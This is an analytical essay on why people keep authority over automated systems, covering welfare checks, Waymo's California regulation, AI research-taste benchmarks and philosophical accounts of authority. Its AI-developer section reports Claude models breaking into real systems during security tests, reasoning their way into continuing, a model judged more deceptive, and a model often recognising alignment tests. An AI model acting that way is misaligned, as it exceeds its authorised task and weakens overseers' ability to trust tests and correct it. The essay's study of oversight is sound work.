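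In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline use a risk score calculated from government records to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in a 2020 study that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling the highest scores required a supervisor's approval. This is some evidence that ordinary officials can do what Green and Himmelreich doubt people can do, though the study was observational and doesn't prove that the children were safer as a result.

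The hotline staff knew what the caller had said, which the tool didn't use, and they could consult the records themselves. They were adding context to a narrow tool, the kind of review that Relins and Birks think can work. If the county gave staff an AI summary instead of the call itself, they would lose much of the information that could alert them to a mistake.

The redesigned workflow that Everett and colleagues tested also helped physicians, but it didn't make them better than the AI alone. An office might want reviewers for reasons other than catching errors, such as hearing the applicant's side.

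Applicants can do some of the checking too. A man who receives a false debt notice knows when he lost his job, and has much more reason than a clerk to look for the mistake. An agency could let software decide routine claims and send every challenge to a caseworker with the time and authority to reopen the file. But many people with a valid complaint won't appeal, because they are ill, afraid of the authorities or unaware that the decision is wrong, so the agency would still have to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

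## Driving: removing the safety driver and keeping the regulator

A welfare office can correct a wrong decision on appeal, but a car's decision about a pedestrian takes effect within a second or two, so regulators wanted a person inside when companies began testing self-driving cars on public roads. The usual argument was that only people can handle rare, strange situations that the car's training data doesn't cover, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Licklider had wanted people available for the same reason.

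California's first testing rules, from 2014, gave this job to a safety driver, a human on the loop who had to sit in the driver's seat and be able to take control immediately, as Automotive Fleet reported. Fitts and colleagues had warned in 1951 that people do this kind of job badly. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) describes two failures from 2018. In March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver on board. In June, a Waymo minivan crashed after its driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the self-driving software. These cases show that having a safety driver did not guarantee safety, but not that the role was useless, since safety drivers may also have prevented crashes that nobody counted.

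### How California let the person go

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed testing without a safety driver from April 2018, and Waymo got the first permit that October. In 2021 the DMV issued permits that let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for their services (California DMV, 2021). Companies didn't then have to drive a set number of miles at one stage before moving to the next, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV added that requirement in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026.

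| Stage | Driver's seat | Evidence needed for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trained driver who watches the road and can take over | 50,000 miles, with reports of collisions, hard braking and system failures |
| Testing without one | Empty | 50,000 more miles, with reports of collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck |
| Commercial deployment | Empty | 25,000 more miles to add, for example, a new area or type of road |

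The company must also write a safety case, which the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Under the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, officials may consult outside experts about the safety case. They approve commercial service only if they are satisfied that the system meets that standard. The company does not have to show that its car drives better than a person.

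Meeting the mileage requirement is, by itself, weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo started had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. At that rate, they would average 0.2 crashes over 50,000 miles. A car that crashed twice as often as people would have about a two-in-three chance of finishing the stage without a crash. So the decision depends mostly on the safety case and how well officials can judge it.

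### What remote staff can and cannot do

People still help driverless cars from a distance, in two jobs that the DMV's rules distinguish. A *remote driver* steers and brakes the car in real time. A *remote assistant* can give the car information or advice, set it a new goal or make it stop, but may not drive it. For example, an assistant might confirm that the van ahead is parked and that the car should go round it, and the software would then do the steering. Assistants need a valid driving licence and training for each type of request. The DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so assistants can work abroad.

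An assistant who waits for requests can help only if the car detects that it needs help. A car that wrongly classifies a closed lane as open may drive in without requesting any. Schneier's proposal to let machines pass hard cases to judges has the same weakness.

Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. Suppose each of 1,000 cars normally needs two minutes of help every ten hours, which keeps three or four assistants busy on average. If every car needs help at the same moment during a power cut, ten assistants will take more than three hours to clear the queue. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency services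 within 30 seconds. They must also explain to the DMV how they choose the number of assistants to have available, but the rules on remote assistants set no minimum.

### The safety record

Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of an expected 1,026 or so. For crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, the reduction was 95 per cent, or roughly 3 crashes instead of an expected 58.

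Waymo calculates the expected numbers by applying the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas to the distance its cars drove. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. This is the right choice, because a car that brakes for no good reason may cause a crash for which the driver behind is blamed. Rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

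The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is therefore a fair standard for predicting what happens if driverless cars replace ordinary traffic, but a low one if they replace sober professional taxi drivers. Earlier in 2026, Waymo also described its human benchmark as covering surface streets, which do not include freeways.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. This figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's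 82 per cent, because the study measured a different kind of crash over an earlier period, but it supports the claim that the cars crash much less than people do. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, because crash data on driverless cars are harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Waymo also did worse than people in Austin, though the study's sample there was probably small, since it ended in 2024 and Waymo had driven only 21 million miles in the city by mid-2026.

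Neither analysis shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause about three in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that Waymo's data come only from urban roads the company had mapped in advance. As with the common-sense tests, a good average can hide rare failures.

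### Off the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars because a software fault could make them drive into closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*).

It happened again in November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"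 warning*, quotes the company's reply that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

A second recall followed, covering 4,488 cars. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times and that Waymo had no final fix as of 28 November. The cars therefore began December barred from California's freeways but still allowed on city streets. The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Meanwhile, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which brings back the safety driver for those tests.

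These failures lend some support to the original claim about human drivers, so step 2 of the capability-ceiling argument may still be partly true. A person who sees cones and workers understands why the lane is closed, and most drivers know not to overtake a patrol car weaving across the road to slow everyone down. But Waymo's record on city streets suggests that this understanding prevents fewer injuries than the car's constant monitoring of the road does, so the conclusion that a person must sit in every car fails there.

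The DMV restricted a system with a better average record than human drivers, without claiming that its officials or anyone else could drive better. Its rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured if operations continue until an investigation is complete. An official can judge this likelihood without comparing the car with a human driver. Like a chess arbiter, the official needs authority and knowledge of the rules, and must also weigh evidence well.

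This kind of authority may still cause injuries, if passengers switch from a Waymo to a car driven by a person and people crash more often. That would be a strong objection to a ban on city streets, where the evidence favours Waymo, but it is weaker for freeways, because Waymo's published benchmark is for other roads. Cars that enter work zones also endanger construction workers, who gain nothing from the ride. And because Waymo's cars run similar software, thousands of them may make the same mistake, whereas a person who drives into a work zone is one bad driver. Even if none of the 11 entries hurt anyone, the chance of an injury per entry could be as high as 24 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.76 to the power 11 is about 0.05). I think the DMV was right to act before it knew how often these entries cause injuries.

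The DMV could limit the ban to freeways because of the April rules. Before then, the only formal penalties it could impose were suspending or revoking a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the agency had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. Now it can restrict a company's roads, hours or fleet size, or order it to put test drivers back in its cars.

Regulators can oversee driverless cars without driving well, but they need to know what happened in a crash. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after allegations that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never got them back. A regulator who sees only what the company chooses to show has little basis for judging its cars, much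 like a clerk who has to review a decision but sees only the score.

### Keeping a person in the truck

California also lifted its ban on heavy driverless trucks in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. In 2023, legislators had passed a bill that would have required a trained human operator in every autonomous vehicle over about 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that existing law already gave regulators enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

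The 2023 bill would have made the DMV report on both safety and employment after several years of testing, before legislators reconsidered the requirement. If driverless trucks had turned out to be safer than trucks with drivers but had also put thousands of people out of work, legislators would have had to decide whether the rule was meant to protect safety or jobs.

The safety argument for keeping an operator in a driverless truck is that a loaded truck does far more damage than a car, so someone should be there to take over. Test results could show that this is unnecessary. An operator might also add little, since the job would be at least as dull as a safety driver's. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 85 per cent of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks, but 61 per cent said that minimum government safety requirements for driverless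 vehicles would address their concerns. A regulator can impose such requirements without putting anyone in the cab.

Better software doesn't weaken the argument about jobs, and may strengthen it. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), industry representatives say driverless trucks can run nearly 24 hours a day because they need no rest breaks. Truck drivers may drive for only 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, so if a rule required a human operator who had to follow the same limits, much of the extra running time would be lost. Supporters of such a rule may accept this loss to protect drivers' incomes, but they should then compare the rule with other ways of protecting them, such as paying for retraining. The job they saved would also be different, since the driver would mostly be watching.

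Accountability is a separate concern. A driver who runs a red light gets a fine and may eventually lose their licence. Since 2026, Californian police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, but the California State Assembly points out that no specified penalty follows. Requiring an operator would give the police someone to fine, though not necessarily the person or company that could have prevented the mistake. After the Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching a television programme, so she deserved some of the blame, but she hadn't designed the software that failed to identify the pedestrian. Legislators who want somebody held accountable for a driverless truck's violations could attach fines to the notices its manufacturer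 already receives.

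## AI developers: supervising systems that may judge better than their supervisors

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The argument for keeping people in charge of AI research therefore can't be that they write the code.

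### Research taste

The usual reason given is *research taste*, the sense of which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the Anthropic Institute took the view in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could already match people at writing code and running experiments, and that taste was the one thing that still clearly belonged to humans. This is the "not yet" form of the capability-ceiling argument, and it supports having humans choose what the machines work on. Some people go further. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reports that both optimists and critics of AI have called taste a human trait that nobody can teach a machine, although there "taste" mostly means an eye for good slides and interfaces.

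*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or modelling people's preferences. The "researcher", either an AI model or a human expert, describes an experiment to a separate coding agent, which writes and runs the code and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use one high-end AI chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt at each task became the standard.

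The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain result and a model reaches it in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on the seven tasks it did not refuse, a strict comparison because it set the model's average against the best expert. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so their speed in matching experts is improving faster than their ability to surpass them.

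Everyone used the same coding agent, so programming skill didn't affect the score. But a high score therefore doesn't show that a model could run the whole project. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 with the separate coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference that chance could easily explain. They didn't repeat the check with Opus 5.5. The researchers also never saw the code, so the test can't show whether people or models are better at spotting a badly built experiment, a skill supervisors need.

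The tasks were also tidier than most research, because each came with a problem and a way to score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the score of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts were never tested without the scoring method. In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

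Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. A critic who still thinks machines lack taste, and now defines taste as originality, therefore needs a test that human researchers would pass.

Another possibility is that machines lack taste in choosing problems. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* separates strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is deciding how to solve it. TasteVal gives the researcher the problem, so it doesn't test strategic taste. In a test of early-stage judgement, Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank experiments based on seven recent papers. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original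 paper. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the experiments the models wrote down first.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs. Researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and models did worse. However, a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* confirmed that the human raters had agreed more than chance only after discussing their ratings with each other. If experts can't agree on which proposals are better until they have talked them over, a model's low score is weak evidence that it lacks judgement they have.

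So machines probably now have the taste to plan experiments when the goal is clear, but the evidence on whether they can choose goals well is thin. Even if people always kept better taste than machines, that would only justify letting them choose the experiments. It wouldn't help them notice a model misusing its access to the company's computers.

### A ceiling on forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control of advanced AI, partly because they think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to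 act against their own interests.

The reason they give is that chance limits everyone's performance, and people are already near the limit. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

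*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and expects to score 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 per cent expects to score 0.22, only slightly worse. But the 70 per cent depends on what the forecasters know. A system that had read every local newspaper might have good grounds to say 90 per cent, and would then expect to score 0.09. So how close people are to the limit of forecasting accuracy depends on how much useful information they are missing, and nobody can measure that by rerunning the election.

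Researchers can rerun AI experiments, though. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of their experiments nine times each to estimate how much of the result was chance. They found that models predicting the results had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast. People may be closer to the best possible forecast in politics, but that claim needs evidence too.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be, but the evidence is less clear. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still beat the best model on its ForecastBench test. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Even that wouldn't refute the prediction, which is that AI won't be meaningfully better than people. In the persuasion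 experiment that Relins and Birks cite, models changed people's political opinions, but those people risked nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this sort, and it is hard to see how anyone could ethically run the test they want. Their broader claim, that AI will far exceed people at few real tasks, looks weaker after results like MAI-DxO's in medical diagnosis.

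In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with some of their critics, the two accepted that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

Most of their other reasons don't require people to be better than AI. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving a system only the access it needs, just as a bank limits who can open the vault regardless of how capable its cashiers are. They want the main defences against harmful AI to lie outside the model, for example in email filters that block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose out to a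 less careful rival.

The case for control still depends partly on there being a ceiling on AI's abilities. A limit on access holds only if the system can't find a way around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without *alignment*, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research as soon as they have trained it.

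### Values that nobody can check

Anthropic gives a different reason for human control in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without realising it, and people can't yet check for these reliably. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development, and to give this priority over its wider ethical judgement. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction.

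This argument would apply even to a model with better judgement than anyone at Anthropic. A club treasurer may understand the accounts better than all the other members, but they should still have someone inspect the books. The members can't tell from the treasurer's skill with money whether the treasurer is honest, and that skill makes an honest treasurer more useful but a dishonest one more dangerous.

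Let *q* be the probability that a model's values are bad in a way nobody has detected, *L* the harm that people could then prevent by correcting it, and *c* the expected cost of wrongly interfering with a model whose values are good. The power to correct is worth keeping when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

If *L* is 100 times *c*, this holds whenever *q* is above about 1 per cent. If a more capable model could do ten times as much harm, *L* is 1,000 times *c* and the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. The reason for oversight therefore becomes stronger as models become more capable, even though the claim that they lack judgement weakens.

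That conclusion assumes that *c* doesn't grow as fast as *L*. *c* will grow somewhat, because wrongly stopping a model that is close to curing a disease does more harm than wrongly stopping a poor chatbot. Anthropic admits in the constitution that the losses from its approach might not be small. One reply is that people can usually restart a model they stopped by mistake, but may be unable to undo what a badly motivated one has done. This reply is less convincing when the model is running something that can't wait, such as a power grid in a storm.

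Better ways of checking a model's values would weaken the argument by lowering *q*. If testers could show that the probability of hidden bad values was only one in 100,000, the power to correct would no longer be worth keeping in either example. So this is also a "not yet" argument, but it rests on people not yet knowing enough about the machine. Anthropic treats it that way and says it expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

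OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). They want shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and they want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. People who want control only as insurance against bad values have little reason to agree, but the warning is more persuasive to those who think that well-meaning systems can also make mistakes, or that people should be able to choose their own future.

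### Capable models that did not behave well

Several events in 2026 showed that a model's ability is a poor guide to whether people can trust it. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each case, testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a real company's database.

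Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures, since the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and varied the evidence available to the model. Clearer evidence that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. They also regretted relying on the model's own account of its beliefs.

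An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. It carried on in most of the replays, so stopping may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training may explain part of that improvement. So greater ability doesn't make a model more trustworthy, but it doesn't have to make it less so.

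The models in these incidents kept to their assigned task, didn't try to hide what they had done, and were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on defences outside the model. But isolation isn't enough on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

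Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, but OpenAI's tests caught a problem in time. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its alignment standards. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Like the officials who barred Waymo from freeways, OpenAI's staff could act on evidence of how the system behaved.

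That evidence is becoming harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But a test that a model recognises is weaker evidence of how the model will behave afterwards, though it can still measure what the model is able to do. Similarly, a learner driver who knows the examiner is watching can't fake the ability to park, but can easily keep to the speed limit for half an hour.

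A model that mistakes the real world for a test may also cause harm by doing things it would otherwise avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give a system important decisions only after it has behaved reliably in less important ones. That is sensible, but it works only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher.

### Inspectors and waiting periods

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law for companies that build the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit how quickly AI could be used to improve AI. According to VandeHei and Allen, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly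 because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

None of this requires anyone to out-think the model. An official enforcing a waiting period has to know when training ended and what the company has used the model for since. Evaluators inside a company could examine records of ordinary use, which may be more revealing than tests that the model recognises, but they would need help. Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it searched about 141,000 transcripts. Its later search covered 481 million, and it relied on Claude to help find other models' misbehaviour by reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

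Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, which Amodei says could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), thinks the company needs to stop and finds 14 days almost laughably short. If it took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, as he optimistically supposes, the waits would add at most 84 days.

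Even the longer wait might achieve less than it appears to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay that pacing might gain a year or two. The delay is short because a company can continue its research during each wait using its previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but companies could do the same under any rule that restricts only the newest system.

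David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, complains, by contrast, that the plan would do too much. He calls it "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that the makers of small specialised models can't. VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them. How far Sacks is right depends on where legislators set the threshold, since a law that covered only the few companies at the frontier would exempt most small developers. Amodei runs one of those companies and would benefit if rivals found it harder to catch up, which is a reason to let someone else set the threshold. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

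A waiting period also has to be long enough for people to learn what went wrong. Anthropic took about six weeks to correct its first account of the July incidents, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, agreed to investigate them for an initial eight weeks. Both periods would fit within a 60-day wait, but a 14-day wait would have ended about four weeks before Anthropic corrected its account.

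## Reasons for human authority that do not depend on being better

An inspector who enforces a waiting period on an AI company doesn't have to be cleverer than the company's model, but the inspector's authority still needs a justification. The test that separated intrinsic from contingent objections to weapons works here too: would the justification still hold if a machine did better than people on every measure? Even one that would still hold may support less human control than people claim. For example, a reason to put people in charge of a hospital's software isn't automatically a reason for a doctor to approve each of its decisions.

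The arguments from human dignity and role-reversibility pass at least part of this test, and the danger of machines having unverified values can grow as they improve. Other reasons for human authority come from political philosophy, liability law and research on why governments pay attention to their citizens.

### What makes you boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to command. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An old analogy suggests that political decisions should go to those who know best, since nobody would put a life-and-death medical decision to a vote. But Estlund points out that even in medicine, a doctor's right to treat patients comes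 mainly from their consent.

Most citizens never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another basis for its authority. He looks for a justification that every *qualified* point of view could accept. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule another, don't qualify, but merely mistaken views can. If one religion were true and its priests knew God's will, atheists would be wrong, but they could still reasonably doubt the priests' expertise, so that expertise would not justify coercing them. The same would apply to a machine that knew the best tax rate, for as long as reasonable people could doubt that it did.

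The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already granted in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate. He doesn't think numbers or fairness are enough to justify authority either. If democracy's only merit were giving everyone an equal chance to influence the result, tossing a coin would be just as fair and much cheaper. People reject the coin because they expect a vote to do better than chance. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials tend to find the truth.

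So people still have to be reasonably good at deciding, which means doing better than chance even if they don't match the machine. A reviewer who approves files without reading them doesn't meet that standard. The argument also depends on reasonable doubt about whether the machine is better. Hardly anyone now disputes a calculator's long division, and it might become just as clear that a machine predicts floods better than people do. Doubt would last longer over tax rates, because people disagree about what counts as a better result.

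Estlund's argument would allow a parliament to let software decide parking appeals without a person approving each decision, so long as citizens could accept the procedure that gave the software this power. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that the software's authority has to stay conditional. If a supposedly superintelligent agent influenced political decisions, nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement, and deferring to it would become "blind deference". Members of parliament would therefore have to be willing to take the parking appeals back even when the software advised against it.

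The philosopher Jason Brennan agrees with Estlund that expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to power, but argues that incompetence can be a reason to withhold it (*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses his reply). His argument is awkward for defenders of human review. Suppose software correctly awards a woman a disability benefit, and a less accurate clerk overrules it. She can ask what makes the *clerk* boss. The clerk can't claim to know best, and can only point to the law that created the job. That may be a good answer, but the legislators still owe the woman a reason for creating a job that makes her worse off.

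### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was more willing to let expertise count. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, has three main conditions, which Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out:

- People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they follow their own judgement.
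- On the matter in question, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority's orders come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to those people.

In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the marina to run well, and doesn't care about inflatable toys, does better to obey the board than to assess each toy herself, so the board has authority over her on this subject. If software would run the marina better still, the first two conditions favour the software. Raz compared following an authority with using "technical devices", because in both cases people rely on their own judgement when they decide to trust the authority or device.

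A defender of the board could say that software fails the third condition because it can't attempt to weigh reasons. The defender would then be making the capability-ceiling argument again, and would have to name a test for the ability to weigh reasons.

Raz also wrote that authorities "must be knowable", meaning people must be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions, though Kirby thinks other parts of Raz's work point the opposite way. Members of the yacht club can check by counting collisions in the marina. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such checks are at risk when the ruler is vastly more capable than the ruled. Rost evaluates an imaginary superintelligent authority against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the authority's scope and making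 it more resilient. Rost thinks the other two need new theory, because citizens couldn't follow the authority's reasons and would have no effective way to contest its power. This second problem would remain even if the machine ruled kindly, because people would still be at its mercy.

Rost's worry about checking performance applies to some tasks much more than others. People can tell whether planes crash without understanding aerodynamics. They would find it much harder to assess a machine that sentenced criminals, because they disagree about what a good sentence is, or one that managed the climate, because the results would take decades to appear.

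Raz's second condition protects decisions that people should make for themselves. As Kirby explains, Raz thought that people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their projects and relationships. Suppose 40 per cent of couples who choose each other divorce, but only 10 per cent of couples matched by software do. A woman could still have good reason to choose her own husband, because part of the marriage's value to her is that she chose it. She might also reasonably take the software's advice. Placani points out that she may have no way to compare the value of a better result with the value of having decided for herself.

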